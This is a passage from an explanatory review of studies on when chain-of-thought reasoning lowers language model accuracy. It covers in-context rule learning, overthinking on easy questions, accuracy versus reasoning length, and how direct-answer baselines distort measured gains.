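For the third task, the model sorted ten vehicles into two classes. It labelled them one at a time, was told after each answer whether it was right, and repeated the list until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. A description such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris" suggested a climate, and climate predicted the class for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, and the earlier answers and corrections stayed in the prompt, so the model could look up the right class by the plate.

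| Model | Passes needed, direct answer | Passes needed, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o stopped improving at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score the climate rule alone would give. Reasoning did help on the first pass, when there was nothing to look up yet.

The right instruction solved the problem here, unlike in the grammar task. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate and check whether it had seen the same plate before, both methods got every vehicle right on the second pass in all 15 trials. The model could evidently use the plates in its reasoning, but by default it looked for a general rule.

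### The three tasks with mixed results

Reasoning often helped on the contradiction task. On one set of statements, GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% and Llama 3.1 70B from 55.6% to 81.6%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did best when answering directly, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. None of the five models changed significantly on the cup task. On the apartment task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points at every level of difficulty. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, mainly because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

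This is roughly what Liu and colleagues predicted. They acknowledge another explanation, that adapting the tasks for models removed what makes them hard for people. In the original apartment experiment, people saw each statement for a few seconds and had to remember it, whereas the models had all the statements in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested whether human failures are a better guide than chance to where chain-of-thought hurts models. They compared their 50 results with random samples of 50 from 378 comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had published. None of 100,000 samples had as large an average loss from chain-of-thought. Psychology therefore seems a good place to look for such failures. But all 50 results come from six tasks that the researchers picked, so the test can't show how common these failures are in ordinary use.

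### Working out a rule from examples

In the grammar and vehicle tasks, the model learns from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it more broadly in *The Curse of CoT*, with 16 models and nine datasets. Each question shows a few inputs with their outputs, and the model must give the output for a new input. In one example, the list 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 becomes 41, 0, 89 because the hidden rule is to keep everything after the first zero. The examples include no reasoning, unlike those in the few-shot prompts of Wei and colleagues.

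| Dataset | What the model must produce | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | A transformed grid of symbols | 10.0% | 7.5% | −2.5 |
| MiniARC | A smaller grid | 17.1% | 10.4% | −6.8 |
| 1D-ARC | A single transformed row | 41.3% | 34.9% | −6.4 |
| RAVEN | The missing symbol in a pattern | 17.3% | 7.4% | −9.9 |
| List Function | A transformed list of numbers | 44.6% | 38.8% | −5.8 |
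| SCAN | Actions for a written command | 62.8% | 60.0% | −2.8 |
| MiniSCAN | A translation between invented words | 20.9% | 17.2% | −3.7 |
| COGS | A sentence in an artificial language | 19.7% | 14.9% | −4.9 |
| SALT | A rearranged, translated sentence | 37.7% | 34.2% | −3.6 |

All figures here are averages over the models. Direct answering beat chain-of-thought on every dataset, by 5.1 points on average, and its lead grew with the number of examples on the two datasets where Zheng and colleagues varied it. More elaborate prompts did worse than plain chain-of-thought. Prompting the model to alternate thoughts with actions scored 8.0 points below direct answering, and prompting it to imagine a discussion among three experts scored 9.6 points below.

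Reasoning did help in some cases, raising GPT-4o Mini's accuracy by 6.4 points on SCAN and DeepSeek-V3's by 3.4 on List Function. Direct answers were less than 21% accurate on five of the nine datasets. These scores come from models available in early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Chain-of-thought probably helps more on symbolic tasks when the model already knows the rule. In a word problem, it knows how to add and subtract and has to carry out the steps, but in these datasets it has to find the rule first. This may be why the results seem to contradict the view that chain-of-thought helps on symbolic tasks, since a grid puzzle or a list of numbers is as formal as an equation. *MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark of altered mathematical rules, shows how much harder finding a rule can be than applying one. GPT-4o Mini got 71.4% right when given the rule and no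 examples, but only 47.3% when given 512 examples and no rule.

### Why reasoning interfered

Zheng and colleagues first tested whether reasoning hurts because it puts several hundred tokens between the examples and the answer. If distance alone did the harm, meaningless text of similar length should do the same harm. They had six models recite between one and eight Shakespeare sonnets, or count down from a number between 50 and 400, before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer, so distance does seem to matter. On MiniARC and COGS, however, models did better after filler than after reasoning, even when the filler was longer, so something in the reasoning itself must also have hurt.

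Next, they cut the conclusion from the reasoning each model had written and placed the rest before the examples, so that the examples were next to the answer again. Accuracy was much better than with ordinary chain-of-thought but still below direct answering. This also supports the distance explanation, but not conclusively, because cutting the conclusion removed any wrong answer that the model might otherwise have repeated.

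A third experiment tested separately whether models could state the rule behind a set of examples and whether they could apply the correct rule when given it. Models were worse at finding rules than at applying them on both datasets tested, List Function and MiniSCAN. On List Function, the share of questions where a model managed both steps was close to its accuracy with chain-of-thought, as expected if reasoning consists of these two steps.

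On MiniSCAN, models managed both steps in only 5.32% of cases, but chain-of-thought gave the right answer in 16.65%, so many correct answers followed reasoning with a wrong rule. Zheng and colleagues give an example from List Function, where Llama 3.1 405B had to keep everything after the first zero. It described a different rule and wrote a program for it that would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40, but then gave the correct answer, 53, 40, 93.

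Zheng and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning and the implicit pattern-matching that produces direct answers both contribute to a chain-of-thought answer. In their account, the explicit reasoning often gets the rule wrong, and the written text weakens the pattern-matching by separating the examples from the answer. They sorted the questions that chain-of-thought got right by whether the model had stated the correct rule and whether it also got the question right directly. Cases where the direct answer was right but the stated rule was wrong were 7.5 times as common as the reverse on List Function, and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN. This fits their account, but they infer an internal process from right and wrong answers, and the result doesn't explain why a model that can follow a pattern so often fails to put it into words.

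Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer a simple mathematical model of how errors build up. If *e* is the error in the model's current belief, each reasoning step changes it to

new *e* = (1 − γα) × *e* − γ × noise,

where γ is how strongly the step changes the belief and α is how well the step addresses the actual problem. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, a step cuts the error to 60% of its size, before noise. With α = −0.4, because the model has asked itself a misleading question, the error grows by 20%. This gives a reason why reasoning might hurt when the model doesn't know what to look for, but it assumes that reasoning works in this way and doesn't test it.

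### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason might avoid these problems, since they can propose a rule, check it and try another. Zheng and colleagues tested three of them on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company that isn't trained to reason, averaged 26.5% when it answered directly and 12.8% when prompted to reason. R1's training seems to have made up for the loss from reasoning, but R1 used about 13 times as many tokens as direct answering. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 18.7% and QwQ-32B 13.5%, below all four models that answered directly.

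Jin and colleagues found larger losses in games with hidden rules. Models read short records of play in chess, poker, dice or blackjack and had to state the rules. Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. But this compares different models, and two of the four reasoning models had 32 billion parameters, against V3's 671 billion. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged whether each stated rule was correct.

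*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) comes closest to repeating the grammar task. It tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model set to low effort, in three experiments with artificial languages. In the experiment most like Liu and colleagues' task, the models judged strings from two grammars and were told after each answer whether it was right. Both improved with practice, and GPT-4o was generally more accurate.

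In the second experiment, the models judged two-phrase sentences after seeing 24 correct ones. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct test sentences, while o3-mini rejected nearly all of them, and in many runs it stated that a sentence had to match one of the examples. In the third, the models learned plural endings for invented words, and in one condition most of the words took irregular endings. Here o3-mini used the regular ending about as often as adults do and could often name that ending, while GPT-4o never named it correctly. Reasoning was a disadvantage in the first two experiments but not in the third.

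Other work suggests that reasoning models can learn well from examples. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), they outperformed other models of similar size when the prompt's examples included written reasoning. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), OpenAI's o3 did best on tasks involving formal languages, though its average accuracy was only 27.8%.

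No published study seems to have repeated the grammar task on the leading models of 2026. Doing so properly would be hard because, as Ariel and colleagues point out, flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off. Researchers could still run the task on open-weight models that have such a switch. This would let them compare the same model with and without reasoning, whereas the o1-preview result compares two different models.

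Losing sensitivity to patterns may sometimes be good. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from Liu and colleagues' grammar result and suggests that implicit bias tests may draw on the same kind of learning, in which a model absorbs which words tend to occur together. If so, reasoning could weaken a social stereotype just as it weakens a model's grasp of a grammar. The study found that reasoning reduced such bias, though not in every case.

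### How far the results apply to simple questions

People often rely on models to pick up a pattern from examples, so these results may matter outside experiments with invented grammars. For instance, someone might give a model ten labelled emails and ask it to label the next one. Reasoning may do less harm there, because the model already has words for most of the categories, such as "complaint" or "invoice". The experiments with invented rules can't show whether it does.

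A second doubt is whether the tasks are simple. Some are, at least for some models. GPT-4o answered 94.0% of the subset of grammar problems correctly without reasoning, and the vehicle task only requires looking up a licence plate. These are the clearest cases of reasoning harming performance on something a model could already do. On most of Zheng and colleagues' datasets, models usually failed with either method, so a loss there shows that reasoning can make a hard task harder.

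In these tasks, the answer depends on details of the examples or the image that the model tends to get wrong or leave out when it writes out its reasoning. Easy sums and questions about familiar facts don't depend on such details, so if reasoning turns correct answers to them into wrong ones, it probably does so in some other way.

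## How extra reasoning turns correct answers to easy questions into wrong ones

A model already answers most easy questions correctly without extra reasoning, leaving few errors for it to correct. Extra reasoning can still change right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy on easy questions can fall even when the model's reasoning is good overall.

Suppose a model's direct accuracy on a set of questions is *a*. Reasoning rescues a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Then

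CoT gain = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *s*,

which turns negative once *a* exceeds *r* ÷ (*r* + *s*). The figures below are illustrative. They assume that reasoning rescues 30% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones.

| Direct accuracy | Points gained from rescued answers | Points lost to spoiled answers | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.0 | 1.5 | +13.5 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 2.4 | +3.6 |
| 97% | 0.9 | 2.9 | −2.0 |

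With these shares, the gain disappears at a direct accuracy of about 91% (0.30 ÷ 0.33). Both shares are the same in every row, and only the number of answers that reasoning can correct or spoil changes. Real shares won't stay constant, though. A model may rarely abandon an answer it finds very easy, and the few questions it misses may be ones that reasoning can't help with. Both shares have to be measured on a set of questions to tell whether reasoning suits it.

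### Rescued and spoiled answers in one easy task

Most studies report only accuracy with and without reasoning, not how many answers changed in each direction. *SyntaxBench* gives enough detail to calculate both counts for one task, in which Qwen3.6-27B judged whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome. With four solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 95.2% with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on. The published test statistic implies that reasoning made 55 of 762 correct answers wrong (7%) and corrected 2 of 38 wrong ones (5%). At these rates, reasoning would lower accuracy on any question set where direct accuracy exceeded about 42%.

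In all 55 cases where reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model rejected a real palindrome. The study attributes these errors to variation in the format of the answers, but the scoring program could read every reply, and mistakes that all go one way look more like errors of judgement. When the prompt had no solved examples, reasoning raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%, which is as good as the model's best score without reasoning. A researcher who tested only one of these prompts could have concluded either that reasoning helps with palindromes or that it hurts, depending on the prompt.

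### Asking the same question 25 times

A model's answers vary between attempts, so a single run can miss rare errors. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of the GPQA science questions, 25 times per prompt. One prompt asked for only the answer, and another added "Think step by step."

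Most of the five models that weren't trained to reason gained on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, at 13.5 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7, while GPT-4o-mini's 4.4-point gain could have been chance. But the share of questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times fell for three of the five, including Gemini 2.0 Flash. The largest drop was 17.2 points, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The share barely changed for GPT-4o and rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

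This strict measure magnifies rare errors. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly has a 0.99^25, or 78%, chance of doing so 25 times in a row. If a model always gets 100 questions right when it answers directly but gets each wrong 1% of the time when it reasons, its average accuracy on them falls by 1 percentage point and its strict score by about 22. This matters less to a person who asks a question once than to a company that runs the same kind of request thousands of times and needs the same result each time.

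GPQA Diamond is difficult for people, but each model answered some of its questions correctly every time without reasoning, so reasoning could lower its score on those questions but not raise it. The benchmark as a whole has since become easy for the best models. Vals AI's results page *GPQA Diamond* (2026) listed a top score of 95.45% in September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

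Asking the three reasoning models to think step by step also did little to help. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3 points on average and 13.1 on the strict measure.

### Correct answers that a model abandons

Final scores can't show where in its reasoning a model lost a right answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut each model's reasoning at every line break and made the model answer from what it had written so far. They call overthinking harmful when the answer is right at some point but wrong at the end, and verbose when the model keeps its right answer but goes on writing.

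| Model and questions | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopping at the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. The difference between the last two columns is the rate of harmful overthinking, which was 22.1% for Qwen3 on GPQA. Nobody could use this stopping rule in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answer.

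The last column probably overstates how well the models do. GPQA questions have four options and Qwen3 wrote about 125 steps on each, so a model that wavers between options may land on the right one by chance. Caldarella and colleagues reply that in their tests with images, harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). Lucky guesses would produce the opposite pattern, so this is a good argument against luck as the whole explanation. Still, an answer that researchers force out of a model halfway through may be only tentative, and changing it is different from abandoning a conclusion. This could explain why some studies reviewed in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) find that self-reflection mostly confirms an answer and rarely changes it.

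In one example, a model had to say what would happen if gulls disappeared from a food web. It first answered correctly that krill would decrease. It then answered instead that herring would decrease, although it explained that herring would increase. Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify 4,842 such failures on questions with images. The models mostly misread the image or drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Calculation errors were not the largest group for any model on any set of questions.

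Overthinking can turn right answers into wrong ones even when average accuracy doesn't fall. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the model VL-Rethinker scored 82.4% without reasoning and 83.6% with it, but it had the right answer at some point on 90.7% of the questions.

### Accuracy rises and then falls with length

If models often abandon right answers, longer reasoning should hurt beyond some point. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) reports that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. Qwen2.5 models wrote 60 solutions of varying length to each of a set of hard competition problems. The best length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model's longest solutions were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than its solutions of the best length.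 Harder problems needed more steps for the best accuracy.

Models write more when a question is hard for them, which weakens this kind of evidence. *ThinknCheck* (2026) tested a small model that checks claims against documents and found that accuracy rose and then fell as replies got longer. It warns that length isn't the cause there, because the long replies went with the difficult cases. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it*, partly avoided this problem by comparing 20 replies to each question. On three sets of competition mathematics, the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 averaged 83.3% when they took its shortest reply to each question, 78.2% with a random reply and 58.9% with the longest.

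A reply may be long because the model made an early mistake and kept trying to recover. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found more unproductive self-reflection in wrong replies than in right ones of similar length, so length is at least partly a result of the model's difficulty with the question.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of extra steps by training small models to add long lists of numbers with a set number of additions per step. For example, a model can add the numbers from 1 to 7 in six steps of one addition or in two steps of three. On sums with 24 additions, one model scored 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The questions were equally hard at every length, so the extra steps themselves lowered accuracy.

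How accuracy changes with reply length varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's replies to 500 competition problems into ten groups, from shortest to longest. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and dropped to 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still scored 84.4% in its longest group, only a few points below its peak.

### Why more steps can mean more errors

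Wu and colleagues explain the curve by the accumulation of errors. Splitting a task into more steps makes each step easier, but every step is another chance to go wrong. In their simplest formula, and leaving out a constant factor,

accuracy = [(1 − *T*/*C*) × (1 − *T*/(*N* × *M*))] to the power *N*.

*T* is the number of operations in the task and *N* the number of steps. *M* is the number of operations that the model can handle in one step, and *C* is the largest task that it has been trained for. The first factor is the chance of picking the right thing to work out next, and the second is the chance of working it out correctly. Here are illustrative values for a task of 10 operations with *C* = 1,000:

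| Steps | Weaker model (*M* = 20) | Stronger model (*M* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 56% | 87% |
| 30 | 45% | 67% |

The weaker model does best with a few steps. The task is easy for the stronger model, which does best with one step, close to a direct answer, and loses 22 points with thirty. This plausibly explains why long reasoning lowers accuracy on easy questions. But the formula counts a reply as correct only if every step is correct, so it doesn't account for a model noticing and repairing a mistake. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts that an intermediate length is best, but objects that Wu and colleagues rely on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty.

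Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that later steps are riskier than early ones because the model has to find the current state of the problem in a longer text, and its attention is spread more thinly. For GPT-4o they estimate an error rate of 2% per step, plus 0.1 points for every step already taken. That gives a 78% chance of getting through 10 steps without an error and a 35% chance for 30 steps. If the rate stayed at 2%, the chance for 30 steps would be 55%. GPT-4o's measured accuracy on puzzles about reordering a list was 78% for 10 steps and 34% for 30. However, Guo and colleagues fitted the error rates to these same results, so the close match is weaker support for their explanation than it seems.

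Guo and colleagues also tested whether training could remove the problem. Llama 3.1 8B improved by only 0.9 points after training on solutions of the ideal length, which they take as a sign of a limit in the architecture. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a 6-layer model trained on solutions of the ideal length beat a 9-layer model trained on mixed lengths. The two studies used different tasks, and Guo and colleagues trained only one model. Their direct evidence about attention is also thin, since the measured increase in the spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors.

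The attention account has little bearing on easy questions. The 10 and 30 steps are the fewest moves that solve a puzzle, so the drop in accuracy shows how models do on harder puzzles, not what happens when they reason too long about a simple one. Guo and colleagues expect reasoning to keep helping on short arithmetic problems such as those in GSM8K.

### Trivial questions with misleading details

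Neither formula accounts for the content of the extra steps, which seems to matter most on trivial questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models something like "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probability or snippets of computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. The correct answer was always 2.

Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right without reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probability statements and about 80% with the code. Gema and colleagues sampled five DeepSeek-R1 replies to each question and ranked them by length. With five irrelevant statements in the prompt, accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest replies to 30% for the longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable on the probability version. The models' reasoning often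 mentioned the simple answer partway through and then returned to the irrelevant details, apparently to use everything in the prompt.

Familiar wording could also mislead models. In one question, the prompt stated the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and started on its complicated solution, although the answer was 1. In the tests that set a reasoning budget, o3 did better when more irrelevant statements made the paradox harder to recognise.

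Reasoning could also replace a sensible first guess with a worse one. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades without reasoning, it relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data. With longer reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this, but in the hidden-grammar tasks reasoning hurt even though the models had examples.

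Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic sets, including GSM8K. They designed their questions to expose failures, so the results can't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. But in real prompts, simple questions are commonly surrounded by irrelevant text, for example when a retrieval system returns loosely related passages.

### Costs and ways to stop sooner

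Unneeded reasoning takes extra time and money even when the answer stays right. Meincke and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts added 5 to 15 seconds per request (35–600%) for the non-reasoning models and 10 to 20 seconds (20–80%) for the reasoning models. When Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked Qwen 3.8 at its default setting to draw a circle, the model began by planning layered rings, subtle animation and a distinctive colour palette.

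The easiest remedy is to ask the model to be brief. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested many such prompts, including ones that asked for bullet points, only numbers or Chinese. At a given response length, nearly all of them gave about the same accuracy. Users could shorten responses a good deal before accuracy fell much.

Hassid and colleagues start several replies at once and stop them all when the first few finish reasoning. Taking the first to finish was as accurate as a majority vote over all the replies and used up to 40% fewer reasoning tokens. A vote among the first three was more accurate than the full vote for the same amount of computation, and up to 33% faster. Wu and colleagues group replies by length and count votes only from the three groups with the most agreement, which beat an ordinary vote on 100 GPQA questions. Both methods need several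 replies per question, so they suit hard questions better than easy ones.

For a single reply, an obvious rule is to stop once the answer has settled. Caldarella and colleagues tested this on their image models by ending the reasoning when the answer stayed the same for several steps in a row:

| Stopping rule | Average steps | Accuracy | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% |
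| Same answer for 5 steps | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% |
| Same answer for 2 steps | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% |

The rule saved up to 70% of the steps but made harmful overthinking more common. It stops the model once its answer settles, whether or not that answer is right, so it can stop a model before it corrects a mistake. DualMind-VLM, a model trained to choose whether to reason, did better. It used 11.2 steps on average, against 23.4 for VL-Rethinker, with almost the same accuracy (66.3% against 66.6%) and less harmful overthinking (8.6% against 11.1%). These are different models, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

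Developers can also train a model to leave out needless steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that such training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six sets of hard questions from 42.3% to 46.5% and shortened its replies from 9,988 to 4,367 tokens. The same training without a length penalty reached 45.7% with 6,613 tokens, so most of the accuracy gain came from rewarding correct answers and useful steps, while the penalty mainly shortened the replies. BottleCap AI retrained the model from the palindrome test to reason more briefly, and reports that the new version, *ThinkingCap Qwen3.6 27B*, uses about half the reasoning tokens with no loss of quality.

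Ordinary training may already push models towards a suitable length of reasoning. When Wu and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct sums, with no penalty for length, it shifted from solutions of mixed lengths towards the 5-step ones that worked best.

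## How the direct answer is obtained changes the measured gain

The CoT gain is the difference between a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting and its accuracy when answering directly. To measure direct accuracy, most studies ask the model for only the answer and score whatever it returns, without preventing it from reasoning first. Many models write out some reasoning anyway, so the direct score includes part of the benefit of reasoning and the measured gain is too small.

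Ariel and colleagues give an example from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The question came down to dividing 10 by 2/3, which is 15. When they told a Qwen3 model to give only the final answer, it wrote 84 tokens, beginning with an explanation of how to divide by a fraction. When they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and let it add only a few words, it wrote "10 × 3/2". This equals 15, but it counted as wrong because the model hadn't worked it out.

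Switching off a model's reasoning mode doesn't ensure that it answers directly. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote a visible reasoning step, such as a calculation or a comparison, in 99.9% of its open-ended replies. Such steps were rarest on yes-or-no questions and most common on open-ended ones. On the open-ended questions, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only replies from near zero to about 40%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points. Much of the accuracy credited to direct answering had probably come from unrequested reasoning.

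Training may be part of the reason some models still reason when asked to answer directly. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that models trained to answer both with and without reasoning carry reasoning habits into the mode without it. With standard training, replies to MATH-500 in that mode ran to 1,085 tokens. A different training recipe cut this to 585 tokens with the same accuracy. Among other changes, it took the reasoned and direct training answers from different questions.

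### Requested and forced direct answers

In 16 of 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed, nothing stopped the model from reasoning before its direct answer. To measure how much this matters, they tested 29 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with up to 35 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500, HotpotQA and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Each model answered every question in three conditions, with any reasoning mode off:

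| Condition | What the model receives | Room to write |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | The question and "Let's think step by step" | 3,072 tokens |
| Requested direct answer | The question and a request for the final answer alone | 1,024 tokens |
| Forced direct answer | The same request, with the opening of the answer already written into the reply | 16 tokens (64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names) |

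Because small changes in wording can change accuracy, they averaged each model's results over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

A requested answer counted as long if it ran past 16 tokens, the usual limit for forced answers. On average, 43% of requested answers were long on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. The share varied widely by model, from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. Another model then read a sample of 2,525 requested answers and found a reasoning step in at most 1% of the short ones on any set. Among the long ones, it found a reasoning step in 63% on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only restated the question or added similar text.

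The reasoning that models did without being asked improved their accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions that they answered at length, requested direct answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced direct answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers to the same questions.

The wording of the request mattered too. Every GSM8K reply was long when the prompt had no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six requests tested, so it is a much steadier point of comparison.

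### Which models seem to gain most

For every pair of models, Ariel and colleagues checked which one gained more from chain-of-thought. Switching from requested to forced direct answers reversed the order of about one pair in five (20% on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard), whereas switching between two prompt templates reversed only 4–8%. Some of the reversed pairs had almost equal gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both methods also changed order. Among six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, 9 of 45 comparisons reversed.

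The choice between requested and forced direct answers made a large difference for the most accurate model tested, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers, chain-of-thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. The smaller gain understates how much the model relies on writing out its reasoning, because it answered 79% of the questions at length even when asked for the answer alone.

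Whether researchers request or force direct answers can reverse the sign of an effect. Showing the models five questions with only their answers (five-shot prompting) lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.67 points when the researchers requested direct answers and raised it by 2.87 points when they forced them. The examples taught the models to answer briefly, which cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. Five-shot prompting looked harmful with requested answers because it removed reasoning the models had been doing without being asked.

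### Correcting for reasoning in the direct answer

A simple correction estimates the requested gain from the forced one. Let *C* be accuracy with chain-of-thought, *F* accuracy with forced answers and *w* the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Requested accuracy is then (1 − *w*) × *F* + *w* × *C*, and subtracting it from *C* gives

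gain over requested answers = (1 − *w*) × (*C* − *F*).

For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, this is (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9), so the long replies explain most of the gap. The table shows its results on a smaller run of 100 questions from each set.

| Question set | Long requested answers | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Forced gain × (1 − *w*) |
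|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA (long = over 64 tokens) | 1% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Counting long replies requires no answer key, and on mathematics 50 questions were enough to estimate *w* well. The correction matters if, for example, a company can use chain-of-thought for only a third of its models and will run the rest with an ordinary request. On MATH-500, choosing that third by forced gains gave up 13.2 points per chosen model compared with the best possible third. Choosing by corrected gains reduced the loss to 0.8 points.

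The correction worked less well on other datasets than on MATH-500. Across the 29 models, it cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 but only from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the researchers also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. On HotpotQA, it didn't help, because long replies were often long names or extra text, and only 20% of replies over 16 tokens contained reasoning. Chain-of-thought also added very little there, so small differences were enough to reorder the models.

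Forcing an answer can also change more than the amount of reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote long replies on MATH-500 (4%), yet it scored 36.2% with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones. Starting the model's reply for it helped in some way that the correction can't account for. Answer format is another complication. When asked for a direct answer, the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually left out the box that the prompt required. This inflated its GSM8K gain over requested answers, which was 85.4 points under strict scoring and 56.8 when the scoring program accepted answers without the box.

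Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither way of obtaining the direct answer is right for every purpose. Someone deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a working system should compare it with the prompt the system would otherwise use, including any reasoning the model writes in response to that prompt. Measuring what written reasoning contributes requires a baseline closer to the forced answer.

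### What this means for earlier findings

Sprague and colleagues' conclusion that chain-of-thought helps mainly on mathematics and logic seems safe. Their models nearly always answered early when given prompts such as "immediately generate the answer", and a comparison with Ariel and colleagues' results also suggests that the models mostly obeyed. Llama 3.1 70B scored 37.0% on GSM8K with the direct prompt that Sprague and colleagues used. Ariel and colleagues measured 33.8% for the same model with forced answers and 54.1% with requested ones, so the 37.0% is much closer to the forced result.

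Leaked reasoning would have made the difference in gains between mathematics and other subjects look too small. Lei and colleagues found the most leaked reasoning on open-ended questions, the format of GSM8K and MATH, and less on multiple-choice questions, the format of most of the other sets. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues found that the gain over requested direct answers was 14.5 points larger for symbolic tasks than for language tasks. Over forced direct answers, it was 18.2 points larger.

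Claims about which models benefit from chain-of-thought prompting are less certain. In 2022, Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues reported that larger models gain more. Ariel and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight series of models, each from one developer. On MATH-500, the gain rose with model size in seven series when measured against requested direct answers, but in only four when measured against forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose in six series against requested answers and in all eight against forced ones.

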